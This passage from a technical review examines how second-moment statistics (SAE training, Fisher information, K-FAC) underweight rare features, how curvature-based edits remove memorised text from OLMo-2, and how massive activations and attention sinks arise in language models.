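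Synthetic data avoid some of these ambiguities because the true features are known. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generate 768-dimensional activations from 16,384 features. The features have similar strengths, but their activation probabilities range from 0.4 down to 0.0005, so their values of pa² vary roughly a thousandfold. They recommend testing SAEs with only 4,096 latents because, they argue, SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than there are true features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) assumes that such an SAE learns roughly the 4,096 most frequent features and leaves out the other 12,288.

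The best SAE in SynthSAEBench had an F1 score of about 0.88 out of 1 for detecting when its matched features were active (F1 penalizes both missed activations and false alarms). Classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the information was available in the activations. Rarity cannot account for all of this gap, because the features were also overlapping, correlated and hierarchical. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that an SAE with too few latents can reduce its squared error by mixing several features in one latent. A rare feature may then be partly represented without having a direction of its own.

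Image models provide similar but weaker evidence. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matches SAE latents to labelled concepts and describes a failure on a rare concept, birds with purple underparts. None of the four images retrieved for it showed the attribute. The paper concludes that match quality depends on how frequent the concept is. This is a single example, though, and the failure could come from the matching or the labels rather than the dictionary.

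Sparsity can also help SAEs. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves in an idealised model that SAEs recover the true features when these are extremely sparse, but generally fail when they are less sparse. This is compatible with the findings on rare concepts. An SAE benefits when all features are sparse, but with a limited number of latents, it is still less likely to learn one for a feature much rarer than the others.

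### Slow learning of rare features

Adding latents may not be enough, because training on squared error also makes an SAE learn rare features slowly. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average gradient for an isolated feature's direction is proportional to the feature's activation probability p. The error in that direction shrinks as exp(−ηpt), where η is the learning rate and t is training time, so a feature that is a hundred times rarer takes a hundred times as long to learn to the same accuracy.

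When many features are learned together, the ratio of the slowest direction's learning time to the fastest's is provably at least the ratio of the largest activation probability to the smallest. For SynthSAEBench, the ratio of activation probabilities is 800. Adam, the optimiser used to train many SAEs, weakens this dependence by rescaling each parameter's gradient. In a simplified analysis of Adam, the lower bound is the square root of that ratio, or about 28.

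Their remedy is to multiply the gradient by the inverse of the latents' uncentred second-moment matrix, which in this model gives the Fisher information for the dictionary. For an isolated feature, this means dividing the gradient by p. If the matrix is exact and the latents' activations are held fixed, all directions are learned at the same rate. So although second-moment statistics can underweight rare features, they can also correct for rarity if they are computed on the latents rather than on the original activations.

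Vafaii and colleagues built this correction into a new kind of SAE and tested it on SynthSAEBench with 16,384 latents, one for each true feature. It detected activity of the rarest quarter of the features better than any other SAE in the comparison. After 1,000 updates, it reached an F1 score of 0.28 on these features. Two versions that used ordinary gradients for the dictionary scored lower even after 100,000 updates. The three versions had separately tuned settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the correction. Over the stretch of training they timed, the method took 12 to 14 times as long as a standard SAE.

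Rescaling also does not supply more examples of a rare feature. The training batches held 2,048 inputs, so a feature with an activation probability p of 0.0005 is active on about one input per batch. Dividing its gradient by p makes the average step larger but amplifies the noise in that step by the same factor.

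## What Fisher information says about rare and shared parameters

Fisher information averages squares over inputs, as covariance does, so it also gives little weight to whatever a network does rarely. To see how little, write g for the vector of derivatives of log q(y | s) with respect to every parameter. The Fisher matrix is the average of g times its own transpose:

F = E_s E_y [ ggᵀ ]

As before, s is an input from the data and y an output drawn from the network's own distribution. If parameter θᵢ has an effect on only a fraction p of inputs, gᵢ is zero on all the others, and the diagonal entry is

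Fᵢᵢ = p × (mean squared gradient on the inputs where θᵢ has an effect)

A parameter that affects one input in 10,000, with a gradient of magnitude 1 on those inputs, has the same diagonal Fisher entry, 10⁻⁴, as a parameter that affects every input with a gradient of 0.01. The average fourth power of the gradient would distinguish them, because it is 10⁻⁴ for the first parameter and 10⁻⁸ for the second.

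The tie correctly describes average behaviour. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) notes that the Fisher matrix locally approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a small parameter change δ, the average divergence between the old and new outputs is about ½δᵀFδ. Changing either parameter by 0.1 gives an average divergence of about 0.0000005. Changing the constant parameter produces this imperceptible divergence on every input, while changing the rare one produces a divergence of 0.005 on one input in 10,000 and none on the rest.

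### What the diagonal leaves out

The diagonal also omits interactions between parameters, a problem unrelated to rarity. Suppose the loss is ½(θ₁ + θ₂)² and both parameters start at zero. Raising both by 1 increases the loss by 2, while raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves it unchanged. The matrix of second derivatives has a 1 in every entry, so the increase estimated from the diagonal alone is ½(1 + 1) = 1 for either change.

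The error of the diagonal approximation grows with the number of parameters that act together. If the loss is half the square of the sum of 1,000 parameters, raising them all from 0 to 1 increases the loss by 500,000, but the diagonal approximation gives an increase of 500.

The diagonal also depends on which coordinates we use for the parameters. The same loss is ½a² when written in terms of the sum a = θ₁ + θ₂ and the difference b = θ₁ − θ₂, and the diagonal then gives the correct increase in loss for both changes. The full matrix gives the same increases in either set of coordinates.

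Superposition should make these interactions common. A layer that represents more features than it has neurons has to spread a feature over several neurons, so each weight contributes to many mechanisms (computations the network performs on some of its inputs), and each mechanism depends on many weights. Training results also provide some indirect evidence. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) reports that methods that take interactions into account usually need about a hundred updates, while methods based on a diagonal need 10,000 to 100,000. However, each update takes much more computation when the method accounts for interactions.

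### What the full matrix leaves out

Keeping the interactions does not solve the identification problem. Suppose each input uses exactly one mechanism, and that mechanism k runs on a fraction pₖ of inputs and gives a gradient of either gₖ or −gₖ. Then

F = p₁g₁g₁ᵀ + p₂g₂g₂ᵀ + …

This has the same form as the covariance of a superposed layer, so the rotation argument applies unchanged. For example, consider two networks, each with two parameters and two mechanisms, where each mechanism runs on a different half of the inputs. The mechanisms have gradients (√2, 0) and (0, √2) in the first network, and (1, 1) and (1, −1) in the second. The Fisher matrix is the identity for both, but changing θ₁ alone affects half of the inputs in the first network and all of them in the second. Methods that decompose the gradients of individual inputs before averaging can tell the two networks apart.

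When a rare mechanism shares weights with a common one, the full Fisher matrix can leave the rare mechanism more exposed than the less accurate diagonal does. Suppose the common mechanism has gradient (1, 1) and runs on 9,999 inputs in 10,000, and the rare one has gradient (1, −1) and runs on the remaining input. The diagonal entries are both 1, as they would be if the rare mechanism did not exist. Suppose an engineer raises θ₁ by 1 and lowers θ₂ by 1. To second order, the damage is 2 on the rare input and 0 on the others, an average of 0.0002. The full matrix gives this average correctly, so an engineer looking for harmless changes would pick this direction first. The diagonal gives 1, which is 5,000 times too high, and would deter the engineer from making the change that breaks the rare mechanism.

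### The true Fisher and the empirical Fisher

Everything above concerns the true Fisher. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) shows that the "empirical" Fisher, which uses only the correct output for each input, can differ greatly from it. For a model that predicts a number f with squared-error loss, each input adds ∇f∇fᵀ to the true Fisher and the same matrix times the squared prediction error to the empirical Fisher. If the model fits its training data perfectly, the empirical Fisher is zero, while the true Fisher equals the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

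The choice between the true and empirical Fisher matters for rare knowledge. If a model gives the correct answer to a yes/no question with probability q, the true Fisher for that answer's logit is q(1 − q) and the empirical Fisher is (1 − q)². At q = 0.99 these are 0.0099 and 0.0001, so the empirical version gives a well-learned fact about a hundredth of the weight that the true one does, in addition to the factor p for rarity. At q = 0.1 the empirical version is larger, at 0.81 compared with 0.09. A high empirical Fisher value can therefore mean that a parameter affects inputs the model gets wrong, or inputs with wrong labels.

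The true and empirical Fisher converge at the best-fitting parameters if the model can represent the true distribution and has enough data for its size. Kunstner and colleagues think both conditions are unlikely to hold in practice, since large networks can fit their training data almost perfectly. They also point out that sampling one output per input from the model gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher with the same amount of computation as the empirical Fisher.

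It is less clear how much the choice affects the methods that use Fisher information. In van de Ven's test on small photographs, drawing one label from the network gave a final accuracy of 83.8 per cent and using the correct label gave 83.3, too small a difference to be conclusive. On handwritten digits, all the versions did about equally well, although their best penalty strengths differed by orders of magnitude. Kunstner and colleagues accept that methods based on the empirical Fisher often work, and suggest this may be because the average squared gradient measures how noisy each gradient is, which is useful in training whether or not the average also measures curvature.

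### Elastic weight consolidation

The use of the diagonal Fisher to score how important each parameter is to an old skill goes back to elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. After a network has learned task A, training on task B minimises

loss on B + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢᴬ)²

where θᵢᴬ is the value of parameter i after task A, Fᵢ is its diagonal Fisher value on task A, and λ sets how much the old task counts. The derivation is Bayesian. What the network knows about task A is a probability distribution over its parameters, and the method approximates this by a Gaussian that is narrow where the Fisher value is high and that treats the parameters as independent.

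Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the Fisher-weighted penalty on handwritten digits, with each task shuffling the pixels in a different fixed way. Ordinary training quickly forgot the earlier tasks. Penalising all weights equally reduced the forgetting but left the network too rigid to learn new tasks properly, so weighting by Fisher values mattered. They also trained networks on ten Atari games in turn, counting human-level play on a game as 1 point. The total stayed below 1 until they added the penalty, which let the network learn to play several games, though it did not match ten separately trained networks. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the work in a paper with the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, and again found much less forgetting, with slightly worse learning of new tasks.

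In one of the original experiments, Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the importance scores by adding random noise to the weights of a network trained on a single game. The network tolerated noise better when it fell mostly on weights with low Fisher values than when it fell on all weights equally, which supports the diagonal as a measure of importance. They then confined the noise to weights that, according to the Fisher information, had no effect on the output, but this reduced the game score as much as the noise that fell mostly on low-Fisher weights. They concluded that the method was overconfident about which parameters were unimportant.

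They suspected the local approximation, which holds only for small changes. Rare use could also contribute, because a weight that matters only in unusual game positions would have a Fisher value of zero if the sample contained none of those positions. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

Sampling makes the second explanation more plausible in general. Van de Ven found that computing the diagonal exactly on 500 images gave 84.6 per cent accuracy, close to the 84.9 per cent from the full training set. But a mechanism that runs on one input in 10,000 would be absent from about 95 per cent of samples of that size. Any weights used only by that mechanism would then get no protection, and losing them would barely change average accuracy.

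Fisher values are more informative about sharing when the analyst computes them separately for different groups of inputs. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared the Fisher values of pairs of digit tasks. When the tasks differed only in a small square of shuffled pixels, the network used similar weights for both tasks in all its layers. When nearly the whole image was shuffled, the early layers used different weights for each task, while layers near the output still shared them. A single Fisher matrix for the pooled data would not have shown which weights the tasks shared.

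### K-FAC

K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, keeps many of the interactions that the diagonal drops. The derivative for a single weight is the activation a that enters it multiplied by the gradient e at its output. The Fisher entry for two weights in a layer is therefore the average of a four-way product, and Martens and Grosse approximate it by multiplying two averages:

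E[a a′ e e′] ≈ E[a a′] · E[e e′]

K-FAC then needs only two matrices for the layer, the uncentred second moments of its input activations and of its output gradients. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its full Fisher matrix has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries. The two K-FAC matrices together have 34 million. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) calls the method arguably one of the most prominent curvature approximations in deep learning.

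The error in this approximation consists of third- and fourth-order cumulants of the activations and gradients, so it would be zero if these were jointly Gaussian. Martens and Grosse knew of no argument for expecting this. In a small digit classifier, they measured a total error of 2,894 over the middle four layers, against an upper bound of 4,135 calculated from the sizes of the cumulants.

K-FAC can give sparse features even less weight than the Fisher matrix does. Suppose an activation a is nonzero on a fraction p of inputs, and the gradient e at the output is nonzero only on those same inputs. The true diagonal entry of the Fisher matrix is p times the average of a²e² on those inputs. K-FAC instead multiplies the average of a² over all inputs by the average of e² over all inputs. Each average contains a factor of p, so the estimate is proportional to p². If p is 1 in 10,000 and a² and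 e² are constant when active, the estimate is 10,000 times too small. The error will usually be smaller in real mechanisms, because other activity adds to both averages, and there is no error if the gradient is independent of the activation.

### Removing low-curvature directions from a language model

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) give the clearest evidence about what sits at the low end of this ranking in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They worked mainly with the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, a language model with public training data, and computed the K-FAC matrices for its feed-forward layers on about 20 million tokens. Each pair of eigenvectors, one from the gradient matrix and one from the activation matrix, defines a direction in weight space. The product of their eigenvalues estimates the curvature in that direction, meaning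 how sharply the average loss rises as the weights move along it.

They first compared activations on ordinary text with activations on passages that the model could recite word for word. At the input to one late layer, the half of the activation eigenvectors with the lowest curvature responded 23 per cent more strongly to memorised text, while the tenth with the highest curvature responded 26 per cent more strongly to ordinary text.

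They then edited layers 23 to 25 of the model, keeping the highest-curvature directions that together accounted for 60 per cent of the total curvature and setting the weights along all the others to zero. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, or of passages recited exactly, before and after the edit.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 |
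| OpenBookQA, with the relevant fact supplied | 88.8 | 89.4 |
| TriviaQA, with a source article supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 |
| PopQA, from memory | 80.7 | 59.8 |
| GSM8K, arithmetic word problems | 67.5 | 44.7 |
| Reciting historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 |
| Reciting passages from the training data | 99.9 | 3.4 |

On a selection of benchmarks, the edited model kept 95 to 106 per cent of its original score on logical reasoning, 74 to 86 per cent on facts from memory and 66 to 74 per cent on mathematics. Outside this selection, multistep arithmetic dropped from 29.2 to 11.6 per cent correct, and a reasoning test about following directions dropped from 70.8 to 62.4 per cent. The edit also did some harm on average, since perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, rose from 19.0 to 22.8.

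The edited model's mathematical mistakes were often in the arithmetic. In one word problem about sheep, it wrote out the same reasoning as the original model but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. On factual questions, accuracy changed by a few points at most for common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78 per cent of its original value for the least common, such as a company's chief executive. This difference is the most direct sign that rarity itself mattered, although the frequency ranking was approximate because it came from an earlier OLMo model with different training data.

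Merullo and colleagues also edited the model using only the singular value decomposition (SVD) of its weights, which requires no activations or gradients. On the 7-billion-parameter model, this did nearly as well as K-FAC, which limits what we can credit to Fisher information. The SVD edit left exact recitation at 3.0 per cent for training passages and 17.5 per cent for quotations, with slightly lower perplexity. K-FAC had a clearer advantage on a 1-billion-parameter model, where 27.7 per cent of quotations survived the K-FAC edit and 39.6 per cent survived the SVD edit.

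The second comparison was with BalancedSubnet, which uses examples of text to forget to learn which individual weights to remove. It left 60 per cent of the quotations intact, since they were not among its examples, but the model scored 61.0 per cent on GSM8K. A chosen set of memorised passages can therefore be removed without much loss of arithmetic ability. The K-FAC edit removed memorised text more broadly, but it also damaged other abilities.

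### Blindness or useful sorting

Earlier work found that the loss curves sharply around individual memorised examples. These results are compatible with that finding, because a direction with high curvature on one input in a million has low curvature when averaged over the whole data set. Merullo and colleagues write that such directions "largely cancel in the average", but the terms in a Fisher matrix are squares, so they can't cancel. Averaging only dilutes them by the factor p.

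This can reasonably be seen as a success for second moments. The K-FAC ranking used no labels for memorised text, yet it put shared computation near the top and much of the recitation near the bottom, although the researchers did need examples of memorised text to choose which layers to edit. They also trained an image classifier with wrong labels on a tenth of its images. A similar edit, which removed low-curvature directions, cut the share of those images given their memorised wrong label from 81.6 to 3.5 per cent and raised accuracy on new images from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent. If Fisher information missed rare computation entirely, removing the bottom of the ranking would not have had such specific effects.

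A low score can mean that a direction does nothing, that it stores one memorised passage, or that it helps with arithmetic, and the score alone can't distinguish these cases. The ranking doesn't separate one fact from another either. Rarity may also not fully explain the arithmetic results. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that low-curvature directions could hold precise and sophisticated structure instead of narrow, rarely useful patterns. Arithmetic may also suffer because a small numerical disturbance is enough to make an answer wrong, whereas a sentence can still make sense after one. The experiments don't measure how often the model uses each direction, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

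The ambiguity matters because engineers use low curvature to decide where they can safely change a model. *CrispEdit* (2026) uses K-FAC to confine edits to low-curvature directions, so that the model keeps its existing abilities. *CurvDelta* (2026) uses similar directions to learn new material and unlearn old material, but accepts a direction only if its eigenvalues are low in both K-FAC matrices. This stricter rule would not necessarily protect a rare mechanism, because its activations and gradients may both be rare.

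The risk these methods pose to rare knowledge depends on the data used to estimate curvature. If an engineer adds inputs that use a rare fact, p rises for the directions that hold it, and their curvature rises too. *CrispEdit* has a version for successive edits that aims to preserve earlier edits along with the model's original abilities. These measures protect facts that someone thought to include, but the methods still treat the directions that hold a rare fact as free to change if the fact is missing from the data.

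## Outlier dimensions and massive activations

Because a rare direction adds a variance of about pa², the largest activations in a language model can dominate the covariance even if they occur on very few tokens. Researchers have often conflated two kinds of extreme values. An outlier dimension is a fixed coordinate whose values are far larger than those in other coordinates on many or all tokens. A massive activation is an extremely large value in a fixed coordinate on very few tokens, typically the first.

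### Findings from 2021 to 2024

Researchers discovered outlier dimensions before massive activations. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) reviews the early work. In 2021, Kovaleva and colleagues found that removing a few outlier dimensions disrupted BERT, an early language model. In 2022, Puccetti and colleagues linked these dimensions to how often tokens occur in the training data.

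*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) reported that one to five "rogue" dimensions out of 768 dominated the usual measures of similarity in four language models. In the final layer of XLNet, one of the four, a single coordinate had a mean of 180, while the other coordinates had a mean of −0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.77.

In a 2022 study of how to run large models with 8-bit numbers, Dettmers and colleagues gave a working definition of an outlier as a coordinate whose magnitude exceeds 6 in more than a quarter of the layers and on more than 6 per cent of tokens.

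Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) described the second phenomenon in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They call an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is around 1,000 times the median or more. On a short text, one middle layer of Llama 2 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, produced about 40,000 activations with a median magnitude of 0.2. Four of them had magnitudes between 477 and 2,622, and these lay in two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

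They also found that, by Dettmers's definition, Llama 2 7B has 10 outlier dimensions and Llama 2 13B has 25, but none of these dimensions contained a massive activation. The definition requires a dimension to be large at 6 per cent or more of tokens, and one that is huge at only two tokens in 4,096 falls far short of that.

### What one spike does to variance and kurtosis

Suppose a coordinate is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 on 1,023 tokens out of 1,024, and equals 1,000 on the remaining token. That token contributes 1,000²/1,024, or about 977, to the average square. The mean rises only to 0.98, so the variance is also about 977. If the other 4,095 coordinates in the layer have unit variance, this one accounts for about 19 per cent of the total variance.

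The variance is correct but gives little information about ordinary tokens. A matched Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 31, would put about 8 per cent of tokens between −3 and 3, whereas 99.6 per cent of tokens in the real coordinate lie in that range.

The excess kurtosis is about 1,017, which is close to 1/p, or 1,024, so it mainly reflects how rare the spike is and contains almost no information about the other 1,023 tokens.

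The rare feature from the earlier section had a strength of 10 on one token in 10,000. It adds 0.01 to the variance, and the spike adds about 100,000 times as much. The feature adds about 1 to the fourth cumulant, and the spike adds nearly a billion. Second moments therefore under-weight rare, moderate activations and over-weight rare, enormous ones, and fourth moments exaggerate the difference much further. An analyst who searches raw activations for the most non-Gaussian direction will probably find the spike before any feature of the text.

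A constant offset changes a coordinate's uncentred second moment but not its variance. If a coordinate equals 30 plus zero-mean, unit-variance noise on every token, its variance is 1 and its uncentred second moment is 901. Covariance therefore excludes the offset, while uncentred statistics, such as the activation matrix in K-FAC, include it.

Real spikes can distort the variance more than the one in this example. Over 100 sequences, the two largest activations in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,557 and −1,507. If they occur only at the first of 4,096 tokens, they add about 2,150 to the layer's total variance. The other 4,094 coordinates would together add about 370 if each had a standard deviation of 0.3, roughly what a median magnitude of 0.2 implies. By this rough estimate, the first token would account for about 85 per cent of the variance.

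### Cosine similarity and PCA

Cosine similarity is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It does not subtract a mean, so a constant offset shared by all tokens makes unrelated tokens look alike. If activations have 4,096 coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, adding 30 to one coordinate of every token raises the cosine between two unrelated tokens from 0 to about 0.18. Adding 180 instead raises it to 0.89.

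Timkey and van Schijndel measured this effect on 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. The average cosine similarity was 0.89 in XLNet's tenth layer and 0.98 in its eleventh, and in each layer a single coordinate contributed at least 99 per cent of it. In two older sets of word vectors, which give each word the same vector in every context, no coordinate contributed more than 11 per cent.

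If the dominant coordinates added the same amount to every pair's cosine similarity, removing them would not change how the pairs rank. Timkey and van Schijndel removed these coordinates and compared the new cosines with the old ones. With one coordinate removed from XLNet's final layer, the new cosines explained only 2.8 per cent of the variance in the originals. With three removed from GPT-2's final layer, they explained 23 per cent. The ranking had therefore depended on a few coordinates. The researchers also set individual coordinates to zero and measured the change in the models' predictions. The coordinates that dominated cosine similarity did not dominate the predictions, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT.

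PCA centres the data, so constant offsets do not affect it, but spikes do. In the worked example, the first principal direction almost coincides with the spiking coordinate. An analyst might mistake this direction for the main axis of variation in the text when it only marks the first token.

Spikes can also create false correlations. Suppose two coordinates are independent except on one token in 1,000, where both equal 1,000. Their correlation is 0.999, so PCA merges them into one direction. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) cites a theory by Queipo-de Llano and colleagues in which massive activations make one direction dominate the spectrum in this way.

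### How a feed-forward block creates a spike

A transformer layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Both read a normalised copy of the residual stream and add their output back to it. In most recent models, the feed-forward block computes

y = W_down ( SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ (W_up h) )

Here h is the normalised input, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. If the gate and up weights of a hidden unit respond to the same input direction, the unit's output grows with the square of the input along that direction.

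Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced the massive activations in Llama 2 7B to its second feed-forward block. They found that SiLU leaves the inputs of spiking tokens nearly unchanged there, which makes every output coordinate a quadratic function of h. In the coordinates that spike, one term dominates:

yₖ ≈ λₖ (s · h)²

The direction s is nearly the same for all these coordinates, so an input along s makes them spike together, and the gains λₖ set the ratios between them. The four values from Llama 2 7B fit this pattern, since 2,622/1,547 ≈ 1.69 and 802/477 ≈ 1.68.

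In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) dispute the assumption about SiLU, which held approximately in only one of the six models they examined. They argue that a single input coordinate triggers the spike. In Llama 3.2 1B, coordinate 894 had a value of 8.8 at the first token, while every other coordinate was below 2 in magnitude. They also gave the block random inputs with no linguistic content. The output contained massive activations when they moved the largest value into coordinate 894, but not when they moved it into coordinate 0 or 1742.

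They also proved that as one input coordinate x grows, the output approaches x² times a fixed vector. This vector is a weighted sum of the columns of W_down, with one column per hidden unit. SiLU removes the units whose gate weight for that coordinate is negative. For coordinate 894, one of the 8,192 hidden units accounts for 99.98 per cent of the sum of squared weights, and its column already has the shape of a massive activation.

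In both explanations, the spike grows with the square of the input. A single coordinate is also a special case of a direction, so the explanations differ mainly in whether SiLU lets everything through or selects a few units.

RMSNorm, the usual normalisation method, divides a vector by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang et al., 2026) found that at the layer of Qwen3-4B where the spike appears, the first token's values lie mostly in coordinates with large learned scales. RMSNorm therefore amplifies this token more than the others, and the feed-forward weights then amplify it much further.

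The first token is a reliable trigger because it can attend only to itself. The attention block therefore applies the same linear map to it in every text, and this map pushes the token towards s. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each vocabulary item first in turn, more than 98 per cent produced massive activations in all seven models they tested. Full stops and line breaks reach a similar state because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

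A spike can form without feed-forward blocks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model with only attention blocks, and its largest activation was 637, compared with 3,818 in an otherwise similar standard model. The spike in the attention-only model built up over several layers.

### The residual stream and attention sinks

Each block adds its output to the residual stream, so a spike persists until a later block cancels it. In Llama 2 7B, the spike appears at the fourth of 64 blocks. The middle blocks typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the spike to the same coordinates, and the 62nd block cancels it by adding a value of about the same size with the opposite sign. The spike therefore distorts statistics from the middle layers much more than those from the last layers.

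Each block receives the spike only after normalisation. Before applying its learned scales, RMSNorm gives every vector a length of √d, so no coordinate can exceed 64 in magnitude when d = 4,096. The spiking coordinates account for almost all of this length, and the token's other values shrink to nearly zero. The normalised vector is therefore almost the same in every text. Chen, Lee and colleagues measured its variance in Llama 2 7B as about 0.0001 per coordinate, compared with about 1 for ordinary tokens (*Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors*, 2026).

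This near-constant vector helps to create an attention sink, a token that receives surplus attention regardless of its meaning. An attention head compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and earlier ones, and gives more weight to closer matches. The weights must sum to one even when no token is relevant. Chen, Lee and colleagues found that ordinary queries had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the sink's key, but about −0.2 with ordinary keys. The head uses the weights to compute a weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors. The sink's value vector is close to zero, so attending to it adds almost nothing to the head's output.

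Massive activations usually appear before the attention sink. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026), a small study of three models, found them two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and in the same layer in Llama. This order fits the idea that massive activations cause sinks, but it does not show that sinks require them.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested the connection by training 7-billion-parameter models with one change at a time. In the table, the sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are.

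| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| DynamicTanh, which acts on each coordinate separately, in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Input-dependent gate on each attention channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Training loss only from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

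Extra normalisation removed most of the spike but hardly changed the sinks. Training only on later positions made sinks much rarer but the spike ten times as large. Spikes and sinks can therefore each exist largely without the other, and they occur together in standard models because of how engineers build and train those models.

In hybrid models, which replace most full-attention layers with linear attention that needs less compute, the spikes instead peak immediately before the remaining full-attention layers. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in 12 public models with up to 397 billion parameters. In 1.3-billion-parameter models, 7 to 27 per cent of the spike remained between peaks when one layer in 12 used full attention, and 78 to 93 per cent when one in three did. Covariances from neighbouring layers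 can therefore be very different in a hybrid with few full-attention layers.

### How spikes form in training

Chance determines which coordinates spike. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three Pythia-410m models trained from different random seeds. No two shared any of their top three spiking coordinates. Within one run, the final top three were in place by about step 4,000 of 143,000.

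The training algorithm may explain why large values line up with single coordinates. The architecture gives the residual stream's axes no special status, but McClendon and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes the alignment to Adam, which rescales each parameter's gradient separately. They also point to a 1.4-billion-parameter model that Park and colleagues trained on a trillion tokens with a different algorithm, which did not develop the usual outliers.

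One explanation for the size of the spikes is that they reduce the gradient reaching the sink token. Many later tokens attend to the sink, so their gradients accumulate there during training. Normalisation divides the gradient that reaches a token by the token's root-mean-square size, so a larger vector receives a smaller gradient. McClendon and colleagues removed large coordinates one at a time in a 51-million-parameter model. The gradient multiplied by the token's root-mean-square size stayed nearly constant, between 0.89 and 0.95, as this explanation predicts. But removing the largest coordinate reduced the token's overall size by only about 5 per cent, so in that small model the reduction in gradient came from many large coordinates together.

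Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, limits the growth. When McClendon and colleagues continued a run without it, the overall scale of activations kept rising, whereas with it the scale fell. The peak size of the spike was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the decay strength. In the 7-billion-parameter experiments, turning off weight decay raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275 and slightly worsened perplexity, from 10.1 to 10.4.

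### Which models have them, and how large they are

In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran the same 5,000 texts, about 19.5 million tokens, through 24 models from eight families. Twenty of the models had massive activations by the 2024 definition. The table gives six examples, with the median magnitude at the token that contains the peak.

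| Model | Peak | Median | Peak ÷ median | Meets definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 122 | 2.2 | 55 | No |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 | 0.58 | 2,600 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7,968 | 13.9 | 570 | No |
| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 | 12.4 | 2,800 | Yes |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.9 | 7,200 | Yes |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 696,320 | 31.2 | 22,000 | Yes |

Parameter count does not predict the peak well. Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B-it are similar in size, but their peaks differ by a factor of 20. Qwen3-32B's peak is also 23 times that of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks. Qwen2.5-1.5B has a large peak but does not meet the definition because other values at the same token are also large.

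The layer at which values peak also varies between models. In Qwen2.5 and gpt-oss, values jump at an early or middle layer and then stay high. In Qwen3.5 and Gemma, they rise gradually and often peak late, so the single early block that explains the spike in Llama 2 7B may not explain every model.

### Whether models need them

Trained models depend on their massive activations. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations in Llama 2 7B to zero at the layer where they first appear, perplexity became infinite and average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 68.95 to 36.75 per cent. Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero did no harm. In six hybrid models, Su and colleagues removed the four largest coordinates at the input to each full-attention layer, which cut average accuracy by 22 to 64 per cent of its original value.

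Sun, Chen and colleagues found that models trained with explicit bias terms in their attention blocks did not develop massive activations. In the table above, the models with extra normalisation, DynamicTanh or an input-dependent gate had much smaller spikes than the standard model and no worse perplexity. Sun, Canziani and colleagues therefore call the spikes an artefact of the architecture.

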